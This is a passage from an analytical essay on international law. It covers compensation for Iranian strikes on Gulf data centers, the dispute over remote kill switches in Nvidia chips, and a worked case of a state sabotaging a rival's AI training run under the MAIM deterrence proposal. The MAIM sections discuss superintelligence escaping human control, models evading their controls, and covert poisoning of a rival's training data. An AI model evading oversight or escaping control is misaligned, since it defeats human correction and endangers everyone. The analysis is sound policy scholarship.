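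Iran might also claim self-defence against the United States. Article 21 excuses lawful self-defence against the attacker, but the Commission left open its effect on third states, so a plea that succeeds against the United States would not automatically defeat India's claim.

### The demand for compensation

The Gulf governments have mostly pursued compensation together and through the United Nations. The Russian news site Vesti reported that in October 2026 their foreign ministers called on the Security Council to make Iran pay for all the damage, in line with a Human Rights Council resolution from earlier in the year. The Human Rights Council cannot order a state to pay, which is presumably why they turned to the Security Council.

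Bahrain repeated the demand on behalf of the GCC before a UN legal committee in early November, according to *Gulf states call on Iran to make reparations for attacks* (2026) from News Made Clear, a site that uses AI to research and write its reports. The GCC's secretary general, Jasem Al Budaiwi, then took the demand to the Security Council (Massoud, *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states*, 2026). He added that any future agreement with Tehran must address the Gulf states' security. Iran again accused countries in the region of assisting American military operations (Dunya News, *GCC urges UN to hold Iran responsible for Gulf attacks, damages*, 2026).

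A general settlement between governments could leave cloud customers with nothing. The Gulf states have homes, ports and oil facilities to rebuild, and they could reasonably trade part of their claim for security guarantees. An Indian customer would have no say in that bargain, and neither would India unless it made its own claim.

The foreign tenants' best hope would be a new body like the UN Compensation Commission, because their governments would not each have to prove a breach. The Security Council would have to create and fund it. The Council funded the original Commission with a share of Iraq's oil proceeds, which it could take because Iraq had lost a war and could not export oil without the Council's permission. The Council has no comparable control over Iran's oil, and a veto could block the attempt.

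## The dispute over remote disabling of Nvidia chips

A state that could switch off chips from abroad could stop a rival's servers without a drone or a break-in. In July 2025 China's internet regulator alleged that Nvidia's H20 chips had such a function. Nvidia denied it, and no evidence for the allegation seems to have become public. American lawmakers were also drafting a law to check where exported chips end up, and by December 2026 it was close to a final vote. The dispute matters to outsiders because the same model of chip can go to buyers in many countries, most of which are not involved in the conflict between the United States and China.

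### What China alleged and Nvidia denied

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, reducing its performance to meet US export limits. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export it anyway, then agreed in July to let sales resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks, meaning hidden ways into the chip. According to TRT World, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also said US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips.

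The statement named no experts and described no function that anyone had found in an H20. Its point about lawmakers was accurate but proves little, because lawmakers who want to require a function in future chips presumably think existing chips lack it. The summons was not a finding of guilt either, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not typically treat a summons as a penalty.

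Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argued against adding such functions in future. Nvidia compared a "kill switch" to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the United States introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip.

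Nvidia's denial does not prove that the chip cannot be disabled remotely, because the company wanted to sell the chip and might not know about a function that another party had added. Independent testing would be better evidence, though even good testing can miss a well-hidden function. The allegation remains unproven, and a state that relied on it to justify a countermeasure would be taking a large legal risk.

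### American location checks

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of the House of Representatives introduced in May 2025. The bill is about finding smuggled chips, but that month Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who later cosponsored it, told Reuters he also wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. His remark may help explain Beijing's suspicion.

The Chip Security Act's requirements became looser over time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated two weeks before the summons, extended the deadline from 180 days to a year. It also required exporters to have chips "secured by" a security mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. That version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in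 *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts periodic on-site audits as one acceptable mechanism, so the Commerce Department could carry out the law without requiring anyone to add anything to a chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Rep. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

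Nvidia has since introduced a location check of its own. On 30 November 2026 it said that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US export control office, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects the requirement to particularly affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

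In its 2025 statement, Nvidia distinguished backdoors from optional software that users control. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for a Malaysian neocloud, so that distinction is now less reassuring. But Nvidia announced the requirement openly, and knowing where a chip is does not let anyone disable it.

Congress may soon go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval the sponsors needed before the package could go to a vote. The bills are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. As Faisal describes them, none of the three requires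 a way to switch chips off. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### If Washington ordered a shutdown

Suppose Nvidia could remotely disable its chips, and the United States ordered it to disable 2,000 of them in Johor, Malaysia, because a Chinese laboratory rents them. Although Nvidia is a private company, Malaysia could treat the shutdown as an American act, because Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility attributes conduct to a state when someone acts on that state's instructions.

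The United States' obligations to Malaysia would depend on what it had ordered. If it only stopped future sales, Malaysia would need a treaty promise, because a state can normally decide what it exports. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans but make an exception for essential security interests. If Nvidia only stopped supplying updates and spare parts, any business that tenants lost as a result would normally be a collateral effect.

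A shutdown of working chips is different because it takes away something that people in Malaysia already own and use. Governments that require a serious effect before they recognise a breach of sovereignty could well find one here, particularly if the chips never worked again. Malaysia could also cite the 1927 *Lotus* case, where the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The United States would reply that it had merely given an order to a company in California. This reply has some force, because governments do give their own companies orders with effects abroad, such as freezing a customer's account, but it is less convincing when the order's only purpose is to stop machines in Johor.

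A breach by China would not excuse any of this towards Malaysia, but Malaysia's consent would. Washington might seek that consent in advance as a condition of supplying chips. The data center's owner could also agree to a shutdown clause when it bought the chips, but that would waive only the owner's right to complain. On-site audits raise a smaller version of the same problem, because American officials would need Malaysia's permission as well as the operator's to inspect servers in Johor.

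A vendor can also come under pressure from a foreign state. Faisal reports that under the MATCH Act, a US bill, companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. The bill gives partner governments 150 days to align their own export controls. If the Netherlands did not do so, it could object that the United States was regulating a Dutch company's work in a third country. China would have a weaker complaint about losing the servicing, unless the Netherlands or the United States had promised it by treaty.

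### Would Nvidia have broken its contracts?

Many customers would have no contract with Nvidia to enforce. Nvidia often sells to server makers, which sell to data center operators, which rent to tenants. A Dutch tenant of a data center in Johor would normally have a contract only with the data center's operator.

An operator that had bought its chips directly would have a better claim. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it obeyed a government order in good faith. That would help Nvidia with chips it had not yet delivered, but it does not cover chips the buyer has already received and paid for. Disabling those looks more like damaging someone else's property. Nvidia would argue that American law gave it no choice, and a court in California would probably give that argument more weight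 than a court in Kuala Lumpur would. Nvidia's public promise that its chips have no kill switches could also hurt its case if the buyer had relied on that promise.

A dispute from July 2025, the same month as the H20 summons, suggests how this could go. Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner went to court in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to withhold them. Microsoft restored them within days, before the court ruled. The case set no precedent, but a vendor with a large business in the customer's country evidently has reasons to settle quickly. Nvidia might find it harder to settle if its own government had ordered it to disable the chips.

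Even if Nvidia broke a contract, that alone would not put the United States in breach of international law. Malaysia would still have to rely on its sovereignty or a treaty.

### When another state tampers with the product

A different state could secretly tamper with Nvidia chips on their way to a rival. Nvidia would have done nothing wrong, and its government may not know about the tampering. Whether that government has a claim would depend largely on where the tampering happened.

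If foreign agents tampered with Nvidia servers in a Singapore warehouse, which finished servers may pass through, they would violate Singapore's sovereignty even if every chip later failed somewhere else. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship owned by the environmental group Greenpeace, in Auckland harbour. The UN secretary-general ruled the next year that France should apologise to New Zealand and pay it $7 million, although New Zealand did not own the ship. Greenpeace later won about $8 million in a separate arbitration, to which France had agreed.

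Taiwan could make the same argument about tampering in a factory there, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and it cannot bring a case before the International Court of Justice. The United States would have a claim if the acting state had sent agents to California or caused serious damage to Nvidia's systems there. If everything happened elsewhere, the chip's American design would do little to support a claim. No general rule gives a state a right to the good reputation of its companies' products, so Nvidia's lost sales would be a collateral effect, like the losses of the bankrupt company in the Commission's example.

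The few comparable cases suggest that states where a product originates rarely press such claims. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company, and used it to sell weakened encryption machines to governments around the world. When journalists exposed the operation in 2020, Switzerland investigated but made no known claim against the United States or Germany. The lack of a claim is poor evidence of what the law allows, because the inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known about the operation since 1993.

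In September 2024, pagers that Israel had turned into weapons against Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon, killing and injuring bystanders as well as members of the group. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. Gold Apollo said it was a victim, and Taiwanese prosecutors investigated before concluding that it was not an accomplice. A vendor whose chips were sabotaged could expect similar questions from its customers, and might lose some customers before it could answer.

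### Chips that reach the wrong buyer

Suppose the acting state tampers with 10,000 chips that it expects a rival's laboratory to receive. The laboratory takes only 7,000, and a reseller sends the rest to a bank in Brazil and a hospital group in South Korea. Unlike NotPetya, the defect cannot copy itself, so it can affect at most 10,000 chips. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. If chips can be diverted to China, they can also be diverted to third states, so the acting state could hardly claim that the diversion was unforeseeable.

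Brazil and South Korea would be in a stronger legal position than the home state of a tenant that rents servers abroad. The bank and the hospitals have the chips on their own premises, so the damage occurs on their states' territory. South Korea could claim a breach of its sovereignty if the failure was serious enough, and the loss of hospital services might defeat a plea of necessity.

A function built into every chip of a given model would expose far more people. Nvidia's 2025 statement lists hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the uses of its processors. The list covers the company's whole range, so disabling one data center model would do less harm than it suggests. But hospitals and traffic authorities rent data center chips too. An order limited to one laboratory's chips would spare them only if the location records were accurate and the function could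 target individual chips.

Buyers whose chips still work may also stop trusting the vendor, but the resulting loss of business is hard to measure. In April 2025 Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and purchase commitments after Washington required the licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the licence requirement, but the backdoor allegation cannot have caused it because the summons came more than three months later. By December 2026 Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, Faisal reports, even though it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. Export controls, Beijing's preference for Chinese chips and fear of backdoors could all have reduced its sales. A tribunal would need evidence that separated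 their effects, such as a buyer's record of cancelling an order because of the tampering.

### The 2015 norm on supply chains

In 2015 government experts from twenty countries, including China and the United States, agreed at the United Nations on eleven norms for states' conduct in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that people can trust the products they buy, and should try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report.

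A secret shutdown function in an exported chip would be hard to reconcile with that norm, whether the vendor's own government or another state put it there. If the vendor disclosed the function to every buyer, it would not be hidden, but it could still be harmful. The location checks in the Chip Security Act are public and do not stop a chip from working, so they seem compatible with the norm.

But the experts described their norms as voluntary and non-binding, so a state does not owe reparation merely for ignoring one. If a defective chip shut down a Kenyan hospital, Kenya could cite the norm when it condemned the state responsible, but it would need a binding rule to obtain compensation.

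The norm could still help Kenya indirectly. A tribunal deciding whether a government took reasonable care might consult the norm as evidence of what other governments expected. The norm could also become customary law if states began to follow it out of a sense of legal duty. The Crypto AG operation is a reason to doubt this will happen soon, since intelligence services value hidden functions and their governments seldom admit to using them.

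Countries that buy many chips could get firmer protection by treaty. Malaysia, for example, could accept American location checks only in return for a binding promise that the United States would not disable chips in Malaysia. If the United States then shut down chips in Johor, it would breach an obligation owed directly to Malaysia, and Malaysia would not have to argue about how much damage it takes to violate its sovereignty.

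## A worked example: sabotage of a training run in a shared data center

A binding promise not to disable foreign chips would matter much more to countries like Malaysia if great powers adopted MAIM, the proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage. Supporters and critics of MAIM mostly argue about whether it would prevent a war, and have written much less about the other customers who share a data center with the target. A hypothetical case can show what those customers would be entitled to under the law and what might protect them from harm.

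### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one state dominate the rest or could escape human control. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to build it, and want to make that threat orderly enough to deter the attempt. A state would start by spying on the rival's project. It could then covertly degrade training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on data centers and, as a last resort, damage them physically.

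They also recommend building AI data centers in remote places, where an attack would endanger fewer people. They want states to be open enough about their projects that a rival can recognise and spare the machines that run everyday AI services.

Putting a data center in a remote place protects the people who would otherwise live near it, but not its cloud customers. If a hospital in Nairobi keeps its patients' records on a server in a distant desert, sabotage that destroys the server has the same effect on the hospital as it would in a city. Transparency helps more, but mainly if the dangerous training run and the everyday services have separate cooling plants.

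Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* comes closer to addressing the tenants' problem. It recommends that anyone who prefers MAIM to an unrestrained race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) keep data centers apart from critical civilian infrastructure. It also recommends against aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker defenses let rivals watch a project and stop it without missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the security this would require as strong enough to keep out non-state actors but weak enough for other states to see the work and sabotage it. A bank would have little reason to keep its accounts in a data center secured this way.

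Tenants face this risk even if no government announces a policy called MAIM. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that such threats or attacks slow American AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three rough estimates: 70% that China would expect a superintelligent America to disempower it, 60% that China would then resort to sabotage, and 60% that the United States would back down. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to explore the circumstances in which Washington might act to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the methods it might use. AGI means AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks.

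### What the critics' objections mean for tenants

Several objections to MAIM are about whether sabotage would work, but they are also relevant to how many outsiders it would hurt. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a laboratory could move its training elsewhere after an attack. A state that has to disable ten data centers to stop one project endangers the tenants of all ten, perhaps in several host states.

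The acting state might also pick the wrong data center and harm its tenants without disrupting the rival's training run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the example of a rival that has started to hide its most advanced work, so its opponent wrongly believes it is using a particular data center. They add that even states with strong cyber forces seem to find severe, targeted damage harder to inflict than smaller, less specific damage.

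Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race, not from MAIM. They argue that states with poor information would attack early and by mistake even without MAIM, and that agreed steps, talks and inspections should make such attacks less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports at least the first point, warning that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war. The reply also has some force for outsiders, since a state that begins with a small disruption gives tenants a warning they would not get before a missile strike.

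Hendrycks and Khoja also reply to critics who doubted that states could reliably tell who was behind an attack. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on this, because the risk of sabotage deters a laboratory's government whether or not it ever learns who did it. They may well be right about deterrence, but Kenya cannot claim compensation from a state it cannot identify. MAIM could therefore work as intended and still leave every injured third state with nobody to claim against.

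The two sides also disagree about the law. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, because they see the state that tries to dominate the rest as the aggressor. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, find much less support for sabotage in existing law. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. They also conclude that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention, so the United States would have no breach to answer with countermeasures.

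Corn and Jensen think that some carefully limited sabotage would break no rule of international law, in which case the acting state would need no excuse. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. They may be right, but until norms change, a state that sabotages a rival has to justify itself under the existing rules.

### The invented case

Suppose a data center has 300 megawatts of capacity. That is about as much as the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, which draws an estimated 295 megawatts according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The rival's laboratory rents 240 megawatts for a single training run, and ordinary cloud customers use the other 60. The laboratory's share would power the equivalent of about 150,000 high-end processors, based on Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana,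 which runs the equivalent of about 471,000 on 751 megawatts.

The acting state disables the site's shared cooling. The ordinary customers lose service for 72 hours and the laboratory loses it for 30 days. The owner must replace $40 million of damaged equipment. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor per hour, the laboratory loses computing time worth about $216 million.

Four of the other customers are foreign:

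- A Kenyan hospital network cannot open its medication records. It diverts ambulances, and two patients receive the wrong dose. The outage costs it $4 million, including what it pays the patients.
- A Brazilian bank's cards stop working. It spends $6 million on recovery and refunds and loses $12 million in profit. Other Brazilian banks are unaffected.
- A Ghanaian ministry permanently loses part of its pension records, which cost $5 million to rebuild. About 200,000 pensions arrive two weeks late.
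- A Dutch start-up pays $100,000 for emergency engineering work and says it lost another $800,000 in profit from a product launch.

Together they lose $27.9 million. A real site would have many more victims. Moffet and Travers note that a 2021 fire at a Strasbourg data center took down more than 3.6 million web pages. The 72 hours may also be optimistic, because many critical components are on back order for years and losing the wrong one can keep a data center offline for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Few tenants would wait that long, but if the hospital network needed ten days to set up elsewhere and its losses continued at the same rate, it would lose about $13 million instead of $4 million.

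This example makes two legal assumptions that favour the acting state. The first is that the rival broke a treaty promise to that state not to train models above a certain size, and ignored a demand to stop and an offer to negotiate. The second is that the sabotage falls short of a use of force, which is debatable given $40 million of ruined equipment. The Lieber Institute analysis notes that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, though no state has said so. If a tribunal considered this sabotage a use of force, it could not be justified as a countermeasure, even against the rival.

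### With the site in the rival's territory

The same four questions apply to each party. Did the acting state owe an obligation to that party's state? Did it breach that obligation? Does it have a defence against that state? What does the acting state owe?

The acting state owed the rival respect for its sovereignty and breached that obligation by wrecking equipment on the rival's soil. But the sabotage is a countermeasure because the rival had broken the treaty, so the acting state owes it nothing for the equipment or the lost computing time. The rival would argue that the damage was out of proportion to its own breach and that the acting state could have chosen a measure that was easier to reverse.

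Kenya's case is harder because the servers were not in Kenya, so the loss of the records was not in itself damage on Kenyan territory. But the two patients received the wrong dose in Kenya, and a state that accepts any rule on sovereignty in cyberspace would find it difficult to argue that injuring people in another country falls below the threshold for a breach. The acting state would contest the causal link, which runs from a cooling plant to a server, a missing record and a doctor's guess. If Kenya establishes the breach, the countermeasure is not a defense against Kenya's claim, and the acting state would owe up to $4 million, or less if the tribunal accepted only the part that follows from the injuries.

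Ghana can instead argue that the sabotage interfered with an inherently governmental function, which Tallinn Manual 2.0 treats as a separate way to violate sovereignty. The manual's examples include delivering social services, which surely covers paying state pensions. Ghana could therefore claim its $5 million without showing damage in Ghana, although the acting state would point out that a ministry should have kept a recent copy of its pension records.

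Brazil's $18 million loss is the largest of the four, but it is a collateral effect and probably gives Brazil no claim. Customers of one private bank faced three days of disruption, but the country's payment system kept running and the acting state broke no promise to Brazil. Brazil would have a serious argument only if the bank had processed payments for most of the country.

The Dutch start-up is in the same position as the bank. Even if the Netherlands could identify an obligation, the firm has no record of profits to prove the $800,000, so it might recover only the $100,000 it paid its engineers.

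### With the site in Malaysia

Suppose the same building, with the same tenants, were in Malaysia and belonged to a Malaysian company. The answers for Kenya, Brazil, Ghana and the Netherlands would not change, because none of their claims depend on where the servers are.

Malaysia, however, has a strong claim. The acting state ruined equipment on Malaysian territory, and the rival's breach of the treaty does not excuse harm to Malaysia. The acting state owes the full $40 million, plus any losses that the data center's Malaysian customers can prove.

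The rival's own position becomes weaker, because nothing happened on its territory and the laboratory, a company, now suffers its $216 million loss in a foreign country. The rival could still allege a prohibited intervention, since the acting state meant to make it change course. But the rival gave up its freedom to decide the size of its training runs when it signed the treaty, so the ban on intervention probably no longer protects that choice. The acting state may therefore not need to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure against the rival.

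| Party and loss | Obligation owed to its state? | Breached? | Does the countermeasure work against that state? | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, site at home ($256 million) | Yes, sovereignty | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Rival, site in Malaysia ($216 million) | Yes, the ban on intervention | Probably not | Yes, if it is needed | Nothing |
| Malaysia as host ($40 million) | Yes, sovereignty | Yes | No | $40 million |
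| Kenyan hospital network ($4 million) | Yes, sovereignty | Arguably, because patients came to harm in Kenya | No | Up to $4 million |
| Brazilian bank ($18 million) | None that fits | No | Not needed | Nothing |
| Ghanaian ministry ($5 million) | Yes, sovereignty over government functions | Probably | No | Up to $5 million |
| Dutch start-up ($0.9 million) | None that fits | No | Not needed | Nothing |

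The acting state owes at most $9 million if the site is in the rival's territory and at most $49 million, plus Malaysian customers' losses, if it is in Malaysia. In either case, the four foreign tenants bear at least $18.9 million of their own losses, less any insurance payout and a credit on their cloud bill.

A saboteur that wanted to limit its legal liability would therefore attack the rival on its own territory. But an attack there carries a greater risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Malaysia has no nuclear weapons, and $40 million is a small price for avoiding that risk. If the rival trains models both at home and abroad, the sites abroad may be the more tempting targets, despite the greater legal liability for harming innocent hosts.

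### If the sabotage would save everyone

So far the acting state has justified its sabotage by pointing to a treaty breach. Suppose instead that it has evidence that the training run will produce a system nobody can control, and that this system would kill most people on Earth, including Malaysians and Kenyans. The sabotage would then protect the states it harms, and the plea of necessity would be much more sympathetic than Hungary's or Argentina's.

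The argument applies only to sabotage meant to prevent a loss of control over AI. MAIM is also meant to stop one state from dominating the others, and a government that sabotages a training run for that reason is mainly protecting itself. A court would want to know which fear motivated the sabotage.

The law leaves some room for a plea of necessity. The International Law Commission's commentary to Article 25 accepts that an essential interest can be one of the international community as a whole, and human survival must qualify if anything does. But lawyers keep the plea narrow. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* quotes James Crawford, who placed it at the "outer edge of the tolerance of international law". Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The plea of necessity*, call it an "oft overlooked" response to hostile cyber operations. A training run is not a hostile operation against anyone,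 so a state that sabotaged one would be asking a court to extend the plea beyond such responses.

#### Grave and imminent peril

Hungary lost partly because it could show only uncertainty. Under the Commission's commentary, however, some uncertainty about the future does not rule out necessity if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The commentary does not specify how likely the disaster must be.

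Suppose the acting state's advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. With eight billion people at risk, the expected loss is 800 million lives, and no government would license a dam or a reactor at those odds. The state can reasonably argue that a 10% chance of losing everyone is itself a grave peril, which exists now even if the deaths never come. But the rival's advisers may put the chance at 0.1%, and a court may not want to choose between two governments' experts. The court would find test results from the rival's own laboratory, such as records of the model evading its controls, far more persuasive than a forecast.

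Timing creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which they say would give rivals time to respond. In court, the same estimate would hurt the acting state's case, because a danger that is a year away leaves time to negotiate. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks the change could take only days or weeks. That would make the peril more imminent but leave the acting state very little time to collect evidence of it.

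#### The only way

A court would ask what else the acting state had tried. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rivals can cooperate even under great mistrust, as they did in the Cold War. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an agreed "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt dangerous AI work on demand. If a laboratory stopped its own run under such an agreement, the data center's other customers would not lose cooling. These alternatives are unavailable if the rival has refused every serious offer. But a serious offer would presumably include stopping the acting state's own comparable runs, and few governments in a race would want to make it.

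Because the site is in Malaysia, the acting state could instead ask the Malaysian government to intervene. That government can order the data center to cut off a customer, and it has as much reason as anyone to avoid extinction. To justify the sabotage, the acting state would have to show that Malaysia had refused, or that a leak of the request would have let the laboratory copy the model and continue elsewhere.

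The sabotage must also protect the interest at stake. A 30-day halt may achieve little if the laboratory has saved its work and can rent another site. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not end it, because algorithms and chips keep improving. A month's delay could still be worthwhile if governments used it to reach an agreement, but the acting state would need a plan for that month.

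The Commission's commentary limits the plea of necessity to conduct that is strictly necessary. If the acting state could have stopped the laboratory without affecting the shared cooling, the plea would not cover the harm to the other tenants, even if the threat of catastrophe was real.

A state also may not plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the situation. Most states with the skill to sabotage a leading laboratory are likely to have leading laboratories of their own, and a government that spent years racing its rival would find it hard to deny that it contributed to the race. This condition may well defeat the plea in the scenarios that worry MAIM's supporters most. A small country with no AI program would have a stronger claim, but it would be much less able to carry out the sabotage.

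#### Serious impairment

The acting state can argue that, on balance, the sabotage protected Kenya's interests rather than impairing them. It would say that Kenya has an essential interest in its hospitals but a greater one in the survival of its people, and that three days without medication records are far less harmful to Kenya than extinction would be.

The argument that the sabotage also benefits Kenya would be convincing if Kenya had agreed with it. Article 25 does not allow the acting state to offset the harm to Kenya with its own estimate of the benefits to Kenya. Kenya may think the danger is small, or that the rival was about to deal with it. If the benefit is so plain, the acting state could have asked for Kenya's consent. A need for secrecy may explain why it didn't, but does not replace that consent.

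Still, the strict reading is hard to accept in the extreme case. If the evidence was overwhelming, no time was left and nothing narrower would have worked, it would be strange to call the acting state a wrongdoer because two Kenyan patients received the wrong dose. A court would probably avoid that conclusion, perhaps by holding that a three-day outage was not a serious impairment. The plea is strongest when the evidence is public and independent, but MAIM's early steps depend on espionage that governments prefer not to reveal.

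If the plea succeeds against Malaysia and Kenya, the acting state can refuse to compensate them, because Article 27 leaves open whether compensation is owed. But everyone on Earth benefits from avoiding a catastrophe, while the losses fall on one building's owner and customers. A government that sincerely believes it has saved eight billion people has no good reason to refuse to compensate a hospital network for its losses.

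### Narrower sabotage

If the acting state interferes only with the laboratory's files and leaves the cooling alone, the bill falls from $49 million to almost nothing. The four tenants lose nothing, and Malaysia has hardly any damage to claim for, though it still has a debatable complaint about the intrusion.

A shorter outage would also reduce the harm, and it would reduce what the acting state owes by a larger proportion. If the hospital network were offline for two hours instead of 72, its costs might fall to about $110,000. But nurses can usually manage with paper charts for two hours, and if nobody in Kenya is hurt, Kenya may have no claim at all, even though the network would still bear those costs.

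Narrow methods also have drawbacks. If the laboratory has copies of its files, the acting state may have to repeat the sabotage many times, and each attempt is another chance to make a mistake. Secretly corrupting a model's training data would also leave the building undamaged, and Help Net Security describes it as a cheap way to degrade a rival's AI. But if the laboratory failed to notice and released the model, hospitals and banks in other countries might rely on its answers. The harm to outsiders would then come later and be much harder to trace.

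Operators and host states can make it easier to sabotage a large training run without harming other customers by giving the run its own building, power and cooling. This costs more than sharing, and the state whose run is targeted might prefer to share a data center with foreign hospitals because harming them would make an attack more embarrassing. Malaysia could require the separation by law for any run above a certain size.

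Critics of MAIM would prefer to make sabotage pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that each make its own systems harder to disrupt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience ahead of restricting progress. Spare capacity and tested backups would protect ordinary tenants as well. Mazarr also recommends dispersal, which could both help and harm these tenants. A laboratory that spreads its training across twenty shared sites is harder to stop, but an attacker could then disrupt other tenants at all twenty.

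### Letting tenants move

Suppose the hospital network could keep a working copy of its records in another region for $300,000 a year. That copy would have saved nearly all of the $4 million. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of such an outage is above 7.5%, and patients' safety justifies buying it at much lower odds. The network can't estimate those odds unless someone tells it that a rival power's most advanced model is training in the same building.

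The acting state could warn the tenants itself, but a warning about a particular site would also reach the laboratory, which could move its work before the sabotage. A general warning is safer because it doesn't identify the target. Governments could agree to treat any site with a training run above a certain size as at risk, and could require operators to tell their customers when a site hosts such a run. This fits the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues already want.

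A state should not be able to escape liability just by issuing a warning. It might argue that a hospital that kept using the data center after the warning is responsible for its own losses. If tribunals accepted that argument, any state could make the people it threatens bear the losses it causes. It would be fairer to reduce a tenant's claim only if the tenant ignored a specific warning and could easily have moved.

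### Paying in advance

The acting state could also promise compensation in advance. In the Malaysian case, $67.9 million would cover the equipment and compensate all four tenants, including the Brazilian bank and the Dutch start-up, to which the state owes nothing. That is less than a third of what it would have cost to rent the computing time the laboratory lost.

An offer of money can help the acting state obtain consent, but it does not make the sabotage lawful and cannot repair a serious impairment of hospital care. Malaysia might agree in advance to let the acting state disable a training run on Malaysian territory under stated conditions, in return for full payment and a promise to spare the other tenants. That consent would settle Malaysia's claim but not Kenya's or Ghana's.

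The offer would also make it hard to keep sabotage covert, because a government that pays the victims comes close to confessing. A common fund would avoid this problem. States with large AI programs could pay into it every year, and a tenant would have to prove only that sabotage caused its loss, not who was responsible. International oil pollution funds already compensate for some spills from unidentified tankers, using levies on companies that receive oil by sea. But the saboteur would pay only a share of the damage it causes, which could make sabotage more tempting. The fund would therefore need the right to recover the whole amount from the responsible state if it were ever identified.
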